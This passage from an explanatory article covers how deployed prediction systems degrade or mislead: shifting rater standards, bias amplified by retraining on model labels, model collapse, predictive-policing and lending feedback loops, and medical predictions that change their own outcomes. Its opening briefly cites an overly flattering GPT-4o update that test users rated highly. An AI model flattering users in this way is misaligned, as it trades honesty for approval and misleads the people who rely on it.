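The same people may rate a model lower over time because their standards have risen, for example after using a better model elsewhere. The company can measure this by having people rate a mix of stored answers from launch and current answers, without knowing which are which. If approval of the old answers has fallen from 90% to 80%, the raters have become stricter. Ratings can also rise for a bad reason, as when test users liked an overly flattering update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

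Finally, raters may come to disagree more, perhaps because answers have become longer and harder to judge, or because the product now serves people who want different things. An ordinary thumbs-down can't reveal this, since only one person rates each answer. The company has to give some answers to two raters and calculate their agreement beyond chance, for which the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

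κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each reject 10% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 94% gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.67. A fall of six percentage points, to 88%, halves the agreement beyond chance and lowers kappa to 0.33.

Inconsistent ratings make faults harder to detect. In the earlier example, about 9,000 ratings per period were enough to detect a bug that affected 16% of requests. If 5% of raters pressed the wrong button, it would take about 31,000. When raters start to agree with each other less often, the company can have them re-rate stored answers from launch. If they agree on those as often as they used to, the new answers are probably harder to judge; otherwise, the raters or their instructions have changed.

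## How does retraining amplify a model's own errors and biases?

A company that finds its system has degraded will often retrain it on newer data. But the system has influenced some of that data while in use, so the new model can learn its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts. The old model's outputs may become training labels, as when a photo site suggests tags and later trains on the ones users accepted. The system's decisions may also determine which outcomes people record, as when police officers patrol where crime is forecast and record the crimes they see there.

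### When outputs become labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train on their own labels. In their main example, some people tag their photos by hand and others accept the tags that a model suggests. The developer collects all the photos and trains a new version:

1. Train the first model on examples that people have labelled.
2. Release the model. Add m new examples with labels from people and k with labels from the model.
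3. Train a new model from scratch on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

The researchers follow one bias statistic, such as the share of cooks that the model tags as women, and compare it with the share in the human labels. Let δ be the most by which a model's outputs can differ from its own training data on this statistic. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias never exceeds

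(m + k) / m × δ

however many rounds follow. The factor in front of δ is 2 if people supply half of the new labels and 5 if they supply a fifth. Without any new human labels, there is no limit.

A simplified version shows where the limit comes from. Let b(t) be the bias of the model in round t, d the bias that each round of training adds, and h the share of human labels, which we can take to be unbiased. Then

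b(t) = d + (1 − h) × b(t − 1)

Suppose each round of training adds a bias d of 2 percentage points, and humans supply a share h of 20% of the labels. The first model, trained only on human labels, has a bias of 2 points. The second has 2 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 points, the third has 4.9 and the tenth has 8.9. The bias settles at 10 points, because at that level the human labels remove 2 points per round, as much as training adds. In general it settles at d / h, which would be 4 points with 50% human labels and 40 points with 5%.

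This version assumes that each model trains only on the latest round of data. Keeping the old data slows the growth of the bias. If the developer started with 50,000 human labels and added 5,000 examples per round, the bias would reach only about 5 points after 90 rounds, but it would keep rising toward 10.

How much bias a model adds depends largely on how it handles doubtful cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which. Two thirds are nurses. A model that always gives the most probable tag will tag all of them as nurses, which adds 33 points of bias in one round. A model that picks tags at random in the same proportions as its training data will tag two thirds of them as nurses and add no bias. However, it will get 44% of the photos wrong, compared with 33% for the first model, so a developer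 who chooses between them on accuracy will pick the biased one.

### What the experiments found

Taori and Hashimoto first tried the procedure on small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, and it did almost no harm. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%.

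A second test used photos of people doing things such as cooking, and looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. About 70% of the human labels for these activities were "female", compared with 90% of the first model's labels. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels. In activities where most of the people were men, the share labelled "female" fell below 10%, so both stereotypes became stronger. Ordinary training caused most of the bias toward "female", adding about 20 percentage points before any feedback, and retraining added another five to seven. A developer who had compared the first model's outputs with its training data would have found most of the problem before launch.

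The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. When the software searched for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it picked at random among likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The rise to 5.7 also exceeded the theoretical limit, which the researchers said was because nothing guarantees that δ stays small for language models. They kept the number down to 0.8 by training the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples. But this made the model far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of the five-word sequences it produced came straight from the training data, so few developers would want to use this method.

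These were simulations, and they assumed that model-labelled examples enter the data at random. In reality, people probably correct the most obvious mistakes before posting, which would weaken the feedback loop. They are less likely to correct a plausible mistake, such as calling a doctor a nurse.

### How accuracy can rise at the same time

In the test with the dogs, accuracy improved by 1.6 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 2.4 points with 50%, even as the bias grew. The training set had increased from 50,000 to 500,000 examples, and more data reduces many kinds of error, but not errors that the labels repeat.

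Suppose a model that tags photos makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 photos. In 20 of them it labels a female doctor as a nurse, and the other 80 are unrelated mistakes. After several rounds of retraining, the unrelated mistakes have fallen to 50, but the mistakes about female doctors have risen to 35. The total is now 85, so accuracy has risen from 90% to 91.5% even though the model mislabels female doctors as nurses 75% more often.

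Testing can also overstate the retrained model's accuracy. If the developer takes test cases from the same stream as the training data, 80% of the "correct" answers may come from the previous model. If that model was 90% accurate, an exact copy of it would match all of those answers and 90% of the rest, for a score of 98% (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90). Only labels from outside the loop would show that the new model was no more accurate than the old one.

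The problem gets worse if people also adjust to the model. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, consider a college that admits students with a classifier, adds the classifier's own decisions to the training data and retrains it every year. Applicants learn what the classifier rewards and improve their applications. In a small example, the college starts with four labelled students, two of them qualified. Four new applicants prepare well, and the classifier accepts them all, although only three have become qualified. Adding those four decisions and two new human labels, one positive and one negative, makes seven of the ten training examples positive, up from half. The next classifier accepts applicants more readily, and under the paper's assumptions the acceptance rate rises every year. If human labels are scarce enough, the classifier eventually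 accepts everybody. In several of the experiments, one human label for every 20 model labels was too few to prevent this.

### Model collapse

Generative models, which produce text or images, can also train on their own outputs. This can lead to model collapse, in which successive models drift away from the original data and usually lose its variety. Rare cases disappear first because a random sample can easily contain none of them. A model trained only on such a sample cannot recover the missing cases.

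Retraining on a model's own output does much less damage when the developer adds the output to the old data than when the output replaces it. Suppose an analyst fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from the curve, discards the old ones, fits a new curve, and keeps repeating this. Values scatter slightly less around their own average than around the average of the curve they came from, so each fit loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 fits, about 37% remains on average. If the analyst instead keeps all the earlier values and adds 100 new ones each time, each new batch is a smaller share of the data, and the average loss never exceeds about 2%.

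Theory for more realistic models reaches similar conclusions. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that variance inevitably disappears when model-generated data fully replaces the original data, but can stay stable when generated data is added to the original. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of collapse for bell-curve data when generated data replaces real data, and reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the result.

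Other recent results are less reassuring. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, on a mixture of real and generated data. Even when 10% of the data in each round was fresh and real, errors built up and the samples spread steadily away from the true pattern, though the experiment used an artificial dataset. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that keeping old data and adding to it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

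1% real data could rescue a model and 0.1% synthetic data could harm one. Both results can be true because the first concerns whether the outputs degenerate altogether, and the second concerns whether additional data still makes the model better. A model could easily remain stable but stop improving. For a company that keeps its original data and adds to it, total collapse looks unlikely, and a gradual increase in bias is the more realistic danger.

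### Where the police look

Even if every label is correct, the data can mislead if the system influences which cases get labeled. Predictive policing is the standard example. The software forecasts where crime will occur, and the police patrol those places more. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area, and the effect fades over time. Residents report some of these crimes, but officers see others themselves, and only in the places they patrol.

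In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. They ran the algorithm on these records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

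So far the model only reproduces biased records, without a feedback loop. The researchers then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%, and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others widened steadily. Critics have questioned the estimates of drug use, but the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the loop does not depend on them, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts. That is right, but the loop does depend on the 20% increase, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

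### Two districts with the same crime

The speed of such a loop depends on how the police use forecasts to assign patrols. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because A had more patrols in the past. The department sends out ten patrols a day, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. The table shows A's share of all recorded crimes.

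| How the department assigns patrols | At the start | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Half to each district | 60% | 55% | 51% |

If patrols are split in proportion to past records, district A gets six new records a day and district B gets four, so the old imbalance persists and each day's data seem to confirm it. If all patrols go to A, its share of the records approaches 100%. The records can show that the districts are alike only if patrols are assigned without using them.

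Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the proportional rule as an urn in which red balls stand for records from district A and black balls for records from district B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

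When crime is equal, the 60% in the table holds only on average. In any single run, crimes found by chance early on influence later patrols, and the share settles at a random value whose likely range depends on the number of starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, it usually ends up between 50% and 69%, but with six and four, it could end up almost anywhere between 30% and 86%. A department with few records could therefore come to strongly favor one district by chance.

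When crime rates differ even slightly between districts, the urn eventually fills with one colour. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, and in the long run every patrol goes to the second. This can take a very long time. If both districts start with 50 records and old records never expire, the total would typically have to pass a trillion records before the second district held 90% of them. The runaway effect is a practical problem when the differences are larger or when the rule for assigning patrols favours the top district. PredPol flags the places with the highest predicted rates, so real use is probably closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

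Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop considerably, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues modeled two Oakland areas where a fair split would send 56.7% of patrols to the area with more crime. When their urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, that area eventually received all of the patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives it about 60%, roughly three points above its fair share. But this result assumes that people report crimes at the same rate in both areas. Where residents distrust the police or expect no help, reports understate crime, and collecting more reports will not correct the error.

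### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of discovered crimes before they reach the model. The more likely police were to visit a district, the more of its records the department discards. In the example with proportional patrols, A gets 60% of patrols and produces six records a day, while B gets 40% and produces four. The department keeps 40% of A's records and 60% of B's, which leaves 2.4 from each. New records now arrive equally, and the old imbalance slowly shrinks. The department could waste less data by keeping every record and dividing each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 6 / 0.6 and 4 / 0.4, or 10 for each. Reported crimes don't need the correction because they don't depend on patrols.

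In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true crime rates. Once the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs, its predictions also fluctuated around the right values, though they remained noisy. A police department could apply the filter without access to the vendor's code.

However, weighting can't help with a district that never gets a patrol, because zero records remain zero at any weight. The department therefore has to keep sending some officers to places where the forecast is low. It also has to know how likely each place was to get a patrol, and which records came from officers and which from residents. Most importantly, the correction assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true rate wherever it goes. If officers search more people in A than in B, A will have more records per visit, and the corrected data will still make A look worse. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that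 their solution might fail if this assumption is wrong. They also studied only two districts at a time.

### Loans that nobody made

A police department that wrongly suspects a district gathers more records there, but a bank that wrongly refuses a group of borrowers gathers no records of whether they would have repaid. The bank therefore has no repayment data to show that the refusals were mistakes.

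This makes some errors last much longer than others. Suppose a bank lends to a group as long as no more than 10% of its borrowers default, and the group's true default rate is 8%. The bank makes 50 trial loans. There is about a 21% chance that, by bad luck, six or more borrowers default, which puts the rate above the limit. The bank then stops lending to the group, so later retraining includes no new cases that could correct the estimate. If the bank had been too optimistic instead, it would have kept lending, seen the defaults and corrected its estimate. Over time, the errors that remain therefore tend to be the unfavourable ones.

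*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that tests on accepted applicants also overstate how well a credit model works, since these are the people it rated as safest. Human judgement can introduce further errors. Suppose loan officers refuse applicants with a court judgment for debt unless they have a wealthy guarantor, and the few they accept repay reliably. A model retrained on the accepted loans, with no information about guarantors, could treat court judgments as harmless. Giving more weight to the few accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones would make this mistake worse.

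Banks often use reject inference to guess how refused applicants would have behaved. In its simplest form, the current model labels these applicants and the next model trains on those labels. This combines both problems in this section, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes stay unknown and its predictions are then used in place of those outcomes.

Kozodoi and colleagues could check such methods unusually well because their data included loans that a lender had approved at random. They developed a more cautious form of reject inference that labels only selected applicants. It beat the alternatives, but they conclude that the approach has only modest potential. They gained more from a better evaluation method, which draws possible outcomes for the refused applicants from prior estimates of their risk, scores the model on everyone and averages over many draws. When they used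 it to decide how many applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%. The result depends on the prior estimates, though, which may carry an old model's bias if they come from one. Random approvals are a more trustworthy check, but a bank has to accept some losses to get them.

### Do these loops occur in practice?

Lenders don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so the problem with refused loans needs little proof. Runaway feedback in deployed systems is harder to establish. The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent empirical reviews of predictive policing software because vendors had not released their raw data. It also noted that the Oakland study did not use predictions from any real deployment.

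Some evidence comes from other fields. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from the number of flu-related searches, and consistently predicted too many from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people blame a change in Google's search suggestions, which began to offer flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the evidence on the wider effects of recommendation loops in online shops as sparse and often contradictory. Platforms restrict experiments, and those they allow are usually short. In the paper's simulation, retraining on purchases generally concentrated sales on fewer products.

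*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the main field test in policing. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol, made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

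An article in the AI Incident Database points out that PredPol's founders did this research, but the trial's design is a bigger limitation than the conflict of interest. The algorithm's and analysts' maps alternated at random from day to day, so any distortion of the crime records by patrols would have affected both. The trial compared the two ways of choosing places, and could not show whether either became more biased over time. Its forecasts also used burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for a system that uses arrests or crimes over which officers have discretion. Their trial therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug arrests.

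*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) comes closer to observing a loop. It studies a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol flagged the 24 riskiest squares in each police district for every shift. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the squares that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare flagged squares with similar ones that officers no longer saw.

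Serious property and violent crime was about 30% lower in the squares that officers saw, or roughly three fewer incidents per 1,000 squares per shift. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, a large increase given an average of 0.49. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Gunshot calls fed the forecasts, so patrols created some of the data that could justify more patrols. But the forecasts also changed how much crime took place, and the fall in serious crime, another input, was about six times as large as the rise in gunshot calls. On balance, patrols in this jurisdiction therefore probably lowered a square's future score.

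The flagged squares also changed over time. Of those that appeared on the daytime list over about nine months, nearly half were listed on fewer than six shifts, and only about 6% on more than 100. This is some evidence against a runaway loop, although different squares could still lie in the same neighbourhoods. Even so, the patrols reduced arrests for serious violent crime among white people without a proportional reduction among Black people. A system can evidently widen a racial gap in arrests without repeatedly flagging the same places.

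More recent evidence is mixed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. It compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. In some settings, the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods rather than Black ones.

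This simulation is useful because, unlike the Oakland study, it compares the software with what the police would otherwise do. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run. But one of their measures, the average share of police in Black and white neighbourhoods, changed fastest in most settings under a hot-spot method based on the last month's crimes. The simulation also treats Baltimore's police records as an accurate record of crime, so it can't measure any bias already in them.

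A convincing field test would have to randomly assign whole districts to forecasts retrained on either ordinary or corrected records, run for months, and then compare how patrols and records diverged. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker was still calling for randomised trials of place-based forecasts.

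## What if predictions change the outcomes they are judged by?

In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, serious crime fell in the squares that PredPol flagged, so the forecasts probably prevented some of the crimes they predicted. In medicine, warnings are meant to prevent the outcomes they predict. If a warning leads to successful treatment, the patient stays well and the warning counts as a false alarm. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment, the patient may die and the prognosis counts as correct. The hospital knows the true outcome in both cases, but the usual performance figures can still improve when the model does harm and worsen when it helps.

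### A useful warning can look like a failing one

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients, and 400 of those flagged would deteriorate without extra treatment. Among the other 9,000, 100 deteriorate. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents half of the 400 cases.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
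| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns. A monitor with a baseline positive predictive value of 40% would raise an alarm even though the system had prevented 200 cases. If the treatment had prevented all 400, positive predictive value and sensitivity would both be zero.

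Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large this effect can become. They took a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered the patients' records to simulate extra treatment after alerts. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell as low as 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, because treatment had saved the patients with the highest scores.

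Retraining the model on the outcomes in the second column would create a real fault, because the model would learn that the warning signs carry a 20% risk. The more effective the treatment, the lower the risk it would learn. If the alert threshold is 30%, the new model stops flagging these patients, doctors stop treating them, and the number who deteriorate returns to 400.

Scotland's health service has faced this problem with its SPARRA score, which estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for almost everyone in the country. General practitioners have had access to version 3 since about 2012 and may follow up high-risk patients more closely. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the records of 4.8 million residents between 2013 and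 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. If that follow-up prevented admissions, version 4 underestimates the risk of the people it helped. The researchers cannot tell by how much, because version 3 was available everywhere.

They propose giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens AUROC and calibration but keeps patients from losing care simply because it was working. This is a sensible stopgap, though it relies on a model whose coefficients date from 2012. Retraining less often would also limit the problem, and a test model fitted to 2014 data showed no significant decline over the next three years.

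### A harmful prediction can look accurate

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the opposite danger with a hypothetical patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. ECMO is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient therefore goes without it and dies. By 2025 the hospital has five years of data in which such patients died without ECMO, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%.

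ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has stopped collecting the data that would show it. A bank that refuses a group of borrowers has a similar gap in its data. The hospital is worse off in one respect, because it does observe an outcome, which seems to confirm the forecast.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can do such harm without any fall in AUROC. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, namely patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing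 tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model ranks patients better than before because the gap between the two groups has widened.

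The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients in constant proportions. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one group. If the hospital treats patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment helps both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful, because one group loses a treatment that worked. The result holds however accurate the model was in earlier tests.

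A change in AUROC can therefore mean opposite things, depending on whom the hospital treats and what it did before:

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
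| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the 1,000 flagged patients in the last, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even with moderate treatment effects, and some raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

Calibration is a better check, but it can also mislead. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. A hospital with an effective warning system should therefore expect the system's calibration to get worse. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the error can suggest whether the model is helping or harming patients. In the radiotherapy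 example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, which suggests harm. But an influx of sicker patients could produce the same error.

Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and most models use many inputs, so the table serves as a caution against taking AUROC at face value, not as a tool for routine monitoring. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some doctors or wards but not others and compares how their patients fare. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is easier, but other changes in care can distort the comparison. The researchers also point out that a low AUROC in a hospital already using a model, as in one outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, may partly reflect cases that doctors prevented.

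Another remedy is to predict what would happen under each treatment. For the transplant patient, such a model might estimate 5% survival without ECMO and 30% with it, and the doctor could base the decision on the difference. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where it is feasible. It requires either data from randomised trials or the assumption that the records contain every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

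### What repeated retraining settles on

The general theory of such feedback comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. The performative risk is

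PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.

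*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the difference. A certain kind of patient has a 50% risk of a serious event without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Suppose doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the predicted risk, and the hospital regularly retrains the model on the outcomes.

| Model | Predicted risk, and share treated | Observed risk |
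|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% |
| After one retraining | 30% | 38% |
| After two | 38% | 34.8% |
| After three | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Eventually | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The last model is stable, and a monitor would find it perfectly calibrated. But patients are worse off than under the original model. Doctors treat fewer of them, so 36% have the event instead of 30%.

The stable model is not the optimal one either. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the optimal prediction is 38.9%, which leads to an observed risk of 34.4%. This prediction is slightly miscalibrated, but its total error is lower than the stable model's because the extra treatment makes the outcome a little more predictable. Even the optimal model is bad for patients if the treatment is safe and cheap. Treating everyone would cut the risk to 10%, but under their rule, doctors would do that only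 if the model predicted a risk of 100%, which would be badly wrong. A low performative risk is good for patients only if the loss measures harm to them rather than prediction error. In the ECMO example, if everyone denied treatment dies, a forecast of 0% survival is both stable and optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of cases can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, β equals γ and ε is 0.4, so the gap between the predictions and their stable value shrinks from 14.3 percentage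 points to 5.7 after one retraining and 2.3 after two.

When people react more abruptly, retraining may never settle. Suppose doctors treat all of these patients if the predicted risk is above 20% and none of them otherwise. The original model predicts 50%, so everyone gets treatment and the observed risk falls to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, so no one gets treatment and the risk returns to 50%. The predictions alternate between 50% and 10% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind. Since many medical alerts have a fixed threshold, hospitals can't assume that retraining will settle.

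The stronger the feedback, the further a stable model can be from the optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the two sets of parameters differ by no more than 2Lε/γ, so stable models are nearly optimal when predictions have little influence. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that, in general, neither property implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal and gives conditions under which a developer can minimise the performative risk directly. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover changes in the data caused by outside events, such as a pandemic or a change in the records system.

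### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York led a study of what this feedback could do to hospital models. The team used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate doctors acting on predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

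| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death | The model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

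The kidney example is the most troubling for a hospital that plans its updates carefully. The model for death was new, so nobody had ever acted on its predictions, but an unrelated tool had already changed which patients died. To know whether its data are fit for training, the hospital would need a record of every model that has influenced its patients' care. Vaid recommends such a record in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

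These loss estimates come from a simulation. Losses at a real hospital could be much smaller, depending on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatments work, so the researchers advise developers to simulate their updating plan separately for each hospital.

### Estimating what would have happened without the alerts

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists methods that can handle such treatment effects among the field's unmet needs. Judging the model only on patients who got no extra treatment, an option that *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses, can mislead because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate, and doctors treat the 700 who look sickest, including 370 of those 400. Only 30 of the remaining 300 deteriorate,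 so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 40%.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the model prevented and add them back. They do this in two parts, the effect of the alerts on treatment and the effect of treatment on outcomes:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment after launch × share treated after launch) − (effect of treatment before launch × share treated before launch)

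corrected positive predictive value = observed value − effect of the model / share of patients flagged

The effect of treatment is the average change in risk among the patients who receive it. In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose doctors treated 3% of patients before launch and 13% afterwards, and treatment lowered their risk by 20 percentage points in both periods. The effect of the model is −0.20 × 0.13 + 0.20 × 0.03, or −0.02. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10, or 40%, which is the true figure. Adding the same two percentage points to the observed rate of deterioration gives 5%. Unflagged patients who deteriorate make up 1% of all patients, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 1 / 5, or 80%.

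The researchers tested this in four scenarios:

- A: The hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model.
- B: The model leads doctors to give an existing treatment to more patients, and everyone who would have received it anyway still does.
- C: Some patients gain the treatment because of the model and others lose it.
- D: As in C, but something else, such as a new blood test, also leads doctors to treat more patients.

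In a simulation of a million patients, 100 doctors relied on the alerts to different degrees. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

The most demanding assumption is that the hospital knows the effect of treatment. Estimating it from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. If the hospital in the example believed that treatment lowered risk by 25 percentage points instead of 20, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 45%. The error is smaller when the model hardly changes the number of treatments, as in an intensive care unit that is always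 full. But the error shrinks only if the estimate is equally wrong before and after launch, which is doubtful when the alerts change who gets the beds.

The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or stay. Epic's sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes, so the method would not apply to it without further work.

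A bigger gap is that the simulated model never got worse. The experiment shows that the correction can prevent false alarms about a sound model, but not that it can detect real degradation. There is reason to doubt that it can in scenario D, where the formula uses the pre-launch rate of deterioration among unflagged patients. Suppose the model starts to miss 200 cases instead of 100. Its true sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, but the formula is still based on 100 missed cases and gives 83%. The estimated positive predictive value also rises from 40% to 50%, so a real decline looks like an improvement. In the other scenarios, the formula uses the current rate and gives the right answer.

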